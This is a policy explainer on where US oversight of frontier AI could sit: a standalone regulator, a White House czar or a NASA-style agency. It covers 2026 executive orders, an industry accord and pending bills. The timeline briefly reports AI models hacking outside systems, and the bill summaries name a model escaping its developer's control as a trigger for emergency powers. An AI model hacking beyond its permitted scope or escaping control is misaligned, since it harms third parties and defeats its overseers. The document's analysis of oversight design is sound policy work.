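# Where to house US oversight of advanced AI: a regulator, a White House czar, the National Security Council or an agency modelled on NASA

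## What the government does now and what a new body would have to do

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. No US federal agency has general power to inspect these models, set binding rules for them or stop their release. Several bills before Congress would create such a power. For now the government has a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, a few presidential orders and a one-page agreement with six companies.

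During 2026 officials, lawmakers, companies and scholars proposed different places to house oversight of advanced AI. Congress could create a standalone regulator, as it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors. The president could appoint a White House coordinator, whom the press would call a czar. A national-security body could do the work, most obviously the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy. So could a civilian technical agency modelled on NASA, which has its own scientists and laboratories and does not license private firms. Others think that existing agencies can do the work, perhaps alongside a standards body that the industry pays for.

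Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary on technology under President Biden, argued in October that Congress and the president are far from agreeing on what government's role should be at all. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposed a commission that would report within six months. It would first ask what the government can already do and what capacity it urgently needs, then turn to enforcement, information-sharing and agreements with other countries. That order seems right, because it is hard to decide where to house oversight before deciding what the overseer would do.

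### Six tasks under one word

"Oversight" covers at least six kinds of work:

- Testing. Someone has to find out what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a chemical weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them.
- Setting standards. A standard can be voluntary, a description of good practice that companies follow if they like, or it can be a binding rule with penalties behind it.
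- Approving or blocking. An office with this power could refuse a company permission to train or release a model, or order the company to withdraw one.
- Investigating incidents. After a model causes harm or gets outside the limits its developer set, an investigator reconstructs what happened. That usually takes a legal right to demand records and question staff.
- Safety research. Methods for measuring and controlling models are still immature, and improving them takes scientists and a great deal of computing power.
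- Coordination. Many agencies hold a piece of the problem. In June 2026 President Trump gave one job, a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do, jointly to the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's standards laboratory and White House officials, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

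The rival designs differ mainly in which of these tasks they take on. A regulator makes binding rules and approves or blocks models. A czar coordinates federal agencies. An agency like NASA would test models and do research but leave approval to another body. So two people who both say they want "an AI agency" may want bodies that share hardly any tasks.

The tasks also need different resources. Testing needs skilled staff, computers and access to models before their public release. Blocking a model needs a legal power that will hold up in court if a company sues. Coordination mostly needs influence with the president. A body equipped for one task can therefore be unable to do another. For example, a testing office might find that a model is dangerous but have no power to do more than report it, which is roughly the position of the Commerce Department's centre today.

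### Legal forms, and which of them need Congress

A president can create some kinds of body with a signature. Others take an act of Congress.

| Form | What it is | Does it need an act of Congress? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | A department or agency whose head serves at the president's pleasure | Yes for a new agency; no for a new unit inside an existing department | NASA, the Commerce Department |
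| Independent agency | Usually a commission whose members serve fixed terms and whom, by statute, the president could dismiss only for cause | Yes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Trade Commission |
| Office in the Executive Office of the President | A staff unit that serves the president directly | No, although Congress has written many of these offices into law | Office of Science and Technology Policy, Office of the National Cyber Director |
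| Task force | Officials from existing offices who work together on one job for a time | No | The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 |

The US Code uses "Executive agency" more broadly than the table does. The federal statute on AI research, CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, uses the definition in section 105 of title 5, which covers departments, government corporations and "independent establishments". The table's narrower sense is more useful for AI oversight because it depends on whether the president can fire the person in charge. That distinction has become less clear, however, because the Supreme Court has recently reduced the protection against being fired that heads of independent agencies had.

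Creating a new agency requires an act of Congress, because the Constitution leaves it to Congress to establish federal offices by law and appropriate money for them. Under a series of reorganisation statutes, presidents could once assemble an agency from existing parts of the government and submit the plan to Congress, as Richard Nixon did to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. That authority lapsed in 1984.

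White House offices are easier to create. George W. Bush set up an Office of Homeland Security by order within a month of the attacks of September 2001, but Congress did not pass the law creating a full department until the following year. Once such an office is more than a year old, however, a federal statute bars it from using other offices' funds to operate unless Congress has specifically provided for it. A task force avoids this limit for a while because its members already draw salaries elsewhere.

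None of this gives the new body any power over a company. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) defines an executive order as a directive to officials within the executive branch to take or stop some action. Such an order can bind a private firm only where an existing statute gives the president or an agency authority over that firm. Biden's October 2023 order on AI illustrates this limit. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) sets out eight principles, the first of which is that AI must be safe and secure, and they bound only the government. The order also required companies to report safety-test results for their largest models to the Commerce Department, but for that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation.

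The duty ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directing three White House advisers to review immediately every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old order. A statute would have been much harder to remove. The bodies a president can set up quickly cannot bind a company, and the next president can dissolve them. This trade-off recurs throughout the debate over where to house oversight.

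### The testing centre in the Commerce Department

The government already has the beginnings of a testing body, which has had three names in three years.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. She placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory best known for measurement. Baird points out that NIST builds consensus standards and has no regulatory role. It does not license or fine companies, and the new institute could not either.

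The institute could only ask companies to let it test their models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it worked with its British counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. They were substantive tests of what were then leading models, but either company could have declined them.

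In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its emphasis moved to national-security risks that testers can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements and made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. A month later the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and in assessing AI from rival countries.

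CAISI usually needs a developer's consent to evaluate a model, but its foreign work is an exception. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it needed nobody's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. CAISI depends on the developer's goodwill to examine closed models, especially unreleased ones, which cause most of the worry about AI.

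In the autumn of 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but it is not an independent agency, because no statute shields its leadership. According to the same article, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A version of the story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the division is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

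CAISSI is still working. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark (a standard set of test problems) from its partnership with CAISSI. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risk that a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST also has its own programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Data that developers have never seen are useful for this because a model trained on the test questions will score higher than its abilities warrant.

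Outsiders cannot read the results of the government's own tests of AI systems, so they have little to check the companies' safety claims against. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) said that such claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors the companies choose. The government's tests are an exception, but while their results stay out of public view, the criticism is close to right for public purposes.

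On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) notes that the bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and that the committee postponed the debate over its funding. The committee also approved three smaller measures for NIST that day, all voluntary for companies: a programme to track flaws and vulnerabilities in AI, guidelines on making federal data easier to use for training, and a pilot project on documenting models.

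A committee vote is an early step, and both chambers would still have to pass the bill. The centre now exists at the discretion of the commerce secretary, who can rename it or change its priorities, as Lutnick did, or close it. A statute would prevent the secretary from closing it, but would not by itself give it power over anyone. Even a permanent CAISSI would remain a testing service if companies could turn it away.

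### The orders and the accord of 2026

Trump's own attempt at oversight began on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

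An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the White House dropped that version about two weeks before the signing, after the industry complained of overregulation. That the companies got the period cut by two-thirds, even though they would have been free to refuse, suggests they had some bargaining power.

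The June order is compulsory for officials, and it gave the agencies that share the classified benchmarking work 60 days to develop that work. But it added no power or budget. Its standard closing provisions say that agencies must carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress has appropriated, and that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the order as a full return to Biden's policy, but it only invites companies to report, which Biden required them to do.

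Two more documents appeared on 29 September, and they are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "Super Intelligence".

One is an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and Trump asked Congress to put the new wording into law. The order's most visible effect on oversight is the extra S in CAISSI's name. It gives no office any of the six tasks.

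The other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does concern safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at a meeting with Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the fullest account of how this would work (*Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, The Hitavada, 2026). As he described it, a company keeps internal controls that can detect problems and reviews its own risks. Outside auditors and evaluators then examine its systems, and its board reads the auditors' reports independently of management.

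The accord is entirely voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; The News International, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*). Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. In Zuckerberg's account, the government does none of the checking. The auditors report to the company's directors, who owe their duties to its shareholders. Outside audits go beyond what some firms did before, but a board that released a model despite an alarming report would not break any law by ignoring the accord.

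The signatories disagree about what they signed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg used similar words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and seemed to treat the matter as more or less closed. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The text allows either reading because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

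### How the question reached the agenda in 2026

- March: The White House (2026) proposes a national policy framework for AI to Congress, which has not enacted it.
- Late May: The White House drops a draft order that would have asked companies for 90 days of access to new models.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary testing up to 30 days before release.
- 4 June: Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a bipartisan draft that would put existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports.
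- 25 June: The House Science Committee votes to write the testing centre into law.
- 29 September: Six companies sign the accord. On the same day The New York Times reports that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.
- 4 October: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
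- 8 November: The Associated Press reports that CAISSI staff are answering informally to the White House.

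## A standalone regulator

A developer can refuse testing by the Commerce Department, and a company that ignores the September accord breaks no law. Supporters of a standalone regulator think only a statute can change this. Congress would create the regulator to make and enforce binding rules for AI companies. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

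The first argument for a standalone regulator is its legal power. A company can sue over an order to hand over records or withdraw a product, and the order would fail without an act of Congress behind it.

A regulator's powers are of little use without staff who understand the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release testing requirement is binding only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A permanent agency is a good place to build up such a staff. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) compares a new agency with an office in an existing department and a White House unit, which could not regulate companies. The think tank expected a separate agency to gather expertise and institutional memory and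 to keep AI oversight from getting lost among a department's older duties, but also to cost the most and take the longest to set up.

Another argument for a standalone regulator is its distance from the president. A regulator will sometimes have to rule against a company whose chief executive is on good terms with the White House, or clear a model from a company the president dislikes. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre already answer informally to a White House office, which leaves them badly placed to do either.

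### Sunstein's commission and Khanna's agency

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the review of federal regulations in the Obama White House, proposed a new body with all of these features. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, set out sixteen short notes on its design, which he called preliminary and tentative. The main ones are these:

- Five members would run the commission, one of them as chair. Sunstein prefers a group to a single head because it deliberates more and brings more points of view to the top.
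- The commission should in principle be independent, to reduce political pressure. Sunstein doubts that Congress can still arrange this after recent Supreme Court decisions. As a fallback, the president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.
- In certain cases the commission might have to consult other officials, such as the secretaries of defense and state and the director of the White House budget office.
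- Within 90 days of its creation it might have to report on the risks and dangers of AI, perhaps in a classified and an unclassified version.
- It could investigate companies and require periodic reports from them.
- It could make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law under which agencies publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court. It would generally have to consider costs and benefits.
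- It could impose civil penalties, which a court could review.
- It could issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats".
- It could coordinate with similar bodies in other countries.

The early report may be hard to produce, because the Senate normally confirms the members of such commissions and might not confirm any within 90 days.

Sunstein leaves open whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether it should license models. The licensing question matters more because it determines what happens when the government is slow. If a licence is required, a company must wait for the regulator's approval before releasing a model; otherwise it can release the model unless the regulator notices a danger and acts in time.

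In a social media post the day before Sunstein's essay appeared, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Companies would have to obtain a certificate that a model is contained before releasing it, and releasing one without a certificate would be a crime. Containment would include a kill switch and a rule that the model needs human permission for "rewriting", presumably of its own code. Khanna also wanted mandatory insurance for AI agents on the open internet and protection for engineers and researchers who report dangers.

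Khanna's two examples work differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress made an independent agency, has its own staff review each reactor design. The Federal Aviation Administration sits inside the Transportation Department and lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress tightened the arrangement in 2020. A lawmaker who copies aviation therefore still has to decide how much of the checking the government should do itself, and the bills in Congress differ on this.

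### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three bills had set out the idea in detail. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department rather than in a separate agency, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would create a new department.

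| Bill | Body | When its power applies | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Before any release of an advanced model | Refuse approval |
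| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Before a company deploys a model, even internally, and in emergencies | Block release, limit the growth of capabilities, require human oversight |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A Department of Artificial Intelligence | A system is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits | Enforce a ban, during a pause on advanced development |

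An office in an existing department is quicker and cheaper to set up, as the Special Competitive Studies Project noted, and can draw on the department's powers. But the department can steer the new office toward its own older goals. Commerce exists largely to help American business, and its secretary serves at the president's pleasure. The three Commerce bills would therefore provide the legal power and, if Congress funded them, the staff, but very little independence from the White House.

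Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, sponsoring it with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and it went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer would write its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. For the very largest developers, a private "independent verification organisation" licensed by the government would judge whether the plan and the safeguards were adequate.

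The new under secretary would license those verifiers, receive incident reports and write rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The main rules would be due 180 days after enactment, and the largest duties on companies would begin after about a year.

The commerce secretary holds the power to stop a model, and must consult the under secretary but can overrule him or her. The power applies only when there is a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

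If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, it would take effect at once, even without a technical assessment. The company would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The secretary would then have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. With one exception, no court could lift the provisional order while it was in force. A court could set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but suing would not suspend it.

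The bill combines a strong emergency power with fairly light everyday duties. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to Khanna's proposal because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for evaluations. Schiff (2026) had earlier called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

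The SAFE AI Act would have the government do more of the oversight itself. Jacobs, Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

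The draft also has provisions on AI that helps build its successors, and Hashim and colleagues consider these its most important feature. The Commerce Department's testing centre could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

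Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill's new department would enforce a prohibition, so its effect would depend mostly on how the bill defines what is prohibited. The magazine Reason attacked that definition in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). If Reason is right about the "precursor" traits, the department would have to start with products already in wide use, whereas the Commerce bills would let a regulator start with new releases.

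None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September, senators did not expect the AI bills before them to advance soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). With one Republican backer, SAFE AI is the only bipartisan bill among the three Commerce proposals.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI bill in Congress. After Politico obtained the draft in October, the company confirmed it was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft's threshold for blocking a model is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. This looks much like the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, and the wording of both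 resembles California's AI law.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that to block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model is dangerous. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

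Given the same evidence on 1 March, a secretary acting under the FRONTIER text could stop the model that day and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the secretary would file a petition, and the model would stay available until a judge ordered otherwise.

Requiring the government to go to court first has some merit, because a secretary who can halt a product for six weeks with almost no judicial review can also use that power to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim, who thinks the draft far too weak, accepts that the executive branch has targeted Anthropic and that the company is trying to protect itself. American law already works this way in other fields. When the Federal Trade Commission wants to stop a merger before it closes, for example, it asks a federal judge for an injunction. Judges can also move quickly in an emergency.

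But merger cases usually allow months of preparation, and the evidence is mostly about prices and market shares. Here a small government office would have to prove a technical claim about a new model to a judge who must give the office's expertise no special weight, and its opponent would be the company that built the model and knows it best. That is a heavy burden when the danger is by definition imminent. A middle course would let the secretary act at once but require a judge to confirm the order within days. This would protect companies from political abuse better than the FRONTIER text does, without leaving a dangerous model in use while the court decides.

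The rest of the draft gives the regulator little to do. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The companies could pay them, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

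### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor

Khanna draws a comparison with nuclear power, but many people in the technology industry believe that the NRC regulated nuclear power almost to death and that a licensing agency would do the same to AI.

A company that wants to build a reactor sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an application with a safety analysis that can run to thousands of pages. Staff check that it is complete enough to review. Engineers then examine the design and the site, including earthquake risk and emergency cooling, and send the company written questions. A committee of outside experts gives its own opinion of the safety analysis, other staff study the environmental effects, and opponents can ask for a hearing before administrative judges. To grant the licence, the commission must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect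 the public.

For decades a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could finish a plant and then be unable to use it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials rejected the evacuation plans. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a combined licence that settles most questions before construction starts. The owner must still show, before loading fuel, that the plant meets the terms of the licence. NRC inspectors then work at the plant for as long as it runs, and the commission can order it to shut down.

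### Did licensing stifle nuclear power?

The critics have good evidence that regulation raised costs. In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators often changed their requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out and redo finished work. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that this "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. The NRC has also been slow to approve newer designs. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, and the NRC took about six years to certify the design. President Trump accepted the critics' case in May 2025 and ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

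Licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot have started the slump in reactor orders, because orders peaked before the NRC opened in January 1975, after Congress split the old Atomic Energy Commission. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after that year's oil shock, and high interest rates were ruinous for projects that took a decade to earn anything. Regulation may also have contributed, since it was already tightening under the old commission.

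Research on construction costs also points to several causes. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. However, rule changes can also raise soft costs by leaving workers idle and supervisors busy.

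Defenders of the NRC can point out that many projects failed or ran late even after it approved them. It licensed 14 large reactors under the combined procedure in the 2010s, and companies have finished two. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where licensing took about four years, construction took more than eleven, and the cost rose from roughly $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The owners of two similar licensed reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas had undercut most of the others. France and Finland have different regulators, and their newest reactors also ran more than a decade late. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023, after the NRC had certified the design, because the expected price of its power had risen by about half.

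Defenders add that the rules responded to real failures, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A serious accident can also harm an industry more than its regulator does. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and most stayed closed for years.

On balance, regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, especially when requirements changed midway, but it does not explain well why so few companies built them. An AI licensing body should therefore avoid changing its tests after a company has spent billions of dollars on training. It would also have to be far quicker than the NRC. A reactor runs for 40 years or more, so its owner can absorb a four-year review. Companies replace their leading AI models within months, so a four-year review would amount to a ban.

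### Would the rules lag behind the technology?

Even a quick licensing office could end up enforcing the wrong rules. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that because AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", writing perfect rules and freezing them in place will not work.

Federal rulemaking is slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. In 2019 Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules suited to new kinds of reactor. The FRONTIER text's 180-day deadline would be very short by these standards, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

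The same bill shows how a rule can become outdated. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. The under secretary must take such advances into account but may only raise the threshold, so lowering it would require another act of Congress.

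Freedman proposes a competitive market of private verifiers, and FRONTIER largely adopts the idea. Each verifier would propose its own testing methods and a plan for keeping them up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke its licence if technology made those methods obsolete. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this approach, arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet and that a licensed industry would draw money and talent into inventing them. It says the best independent work now comes from a few small organisations.

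The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be both quicker and more independent than private verifiers, because there are only about five frontier developers to examine and a private verification industry would first have to be built. That seems right for the next few years, but the argument for a private market gets stronger if the number of frontier developers grows.

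Another reply is to keep officials close to the work. Orynbayev (2026), a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, argued in *We need a Department of AI* that civil servants who stay near AI companies would understand the technology better and draft rules sooner. SAFE AI's embedded evaluators would put this into practice. Officials who spend every day inside a company may also come to share its views, a familiar problem in bank supervision.

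The objection also applies with more force to the alternatives than to a regulator. An agency with rulemaking power can change a rule without waiting for Congress, but nobody could do so under Anthropic's draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and so would much of the July FRONTIER Act. The three pending Commerce bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could act while the federal regulator was still writing its rules.

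Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed gathering evidence before choosing an institution. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, their bill would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems and recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress within 360 days, possibly including a new agency. Waiting for this evidence would make the rules fit the technology better, but Congress would have to pass a second law to create them.

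Emergency powers are the best protection during any such wait, because they depend on a finding of danger and can take effect before the detailed rules do. SAFE AI seems designed with this in mind, since the secretary's power to issue halting orders would take effect well over a year before most of the other measures. During those months, though, the secretary would rely on what the government's testers could find out, and the testers would still need the companies' permission to examine unreleased models.

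## A White House czar

A president can put a coordinator, or czar, in charge of AI within a day, without waiting for Congress. Most czars work in the White House with a small staff. Few have statutory powers of their own, so their influence depends largely on how much the president listens to them.

President Trump has had two AI czars in his second term. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held the post from January 2025 to March 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the second in October 2026, when Trump chose him to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

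### Why a president would want a coordinator

AI affects the work of almost every federal department. Commerce tests models and controls exports of AI chips. The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces, the Energy Department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the Treasury has to worry about what an AI model that can hack could do to banks. A regulator inside Commerce could write rules for AI developers but could not tell the Pentagon which AI to buy.

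Cabinet secretaries are also formally equals, so none can give another an order. When they disagree, someone has to take the dispute to the president or settle it in the president's name. The under secretary whom the July FRONTIER Act would put in charge of AI would be junior to almost everyone else involved in such a dispute.

A coordinator can start quickly too. President Obama named Ron Klain to run the response to Ebola in October 2014, less than three weeks after doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States. Klain left four months later, when the outbreak no longer threatened the country.

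The best precedent for AI is probably the response to the Year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council by executive order and put John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, in charge. Koskinen could not order a bank or a power company to fix its software. He organised working groups for more than 25 parts of the economy, while the budget office published quarterly reports on which agencies were behind. Congress supplied more than $3 billion in emergency money and passed a law limiting companies' liability for what they disclosed about their readiness. Few important systems failed on 1 January 2000. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave much of the credit to leadership at the top of government and cooperation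 with industry.

But Koskinen had an advantage that an AI czar lacks. No company stood to gain from a computer crash, so his job was mostly to help people do what they already wanted to, whereas an AI company can gain a great deal by releasing a model before its rivals.

### David Sacks, 2025–2026

Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any year, or about half of the working days. He kept his position at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded.

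Sacks got a good deal done in that time. He was one of the three advisers who reviewed Biden's AI policies for Trump and drew up the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule that would have limited sales of AI chips to most countries. Sacks had publicly attacked the rule. He also helped negotiate large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

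He had less success with state AI laws, which he wanted Congress to override. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asking Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft legislation. Congress has still not enacted the White House's March 2026 framework. So on AI, Sacks succeeded where the president or a department already had the legal power to act. He did get a stablecoin law through Congress in 2025, but a well-funded cryptocurrency industry was lobbying for it.

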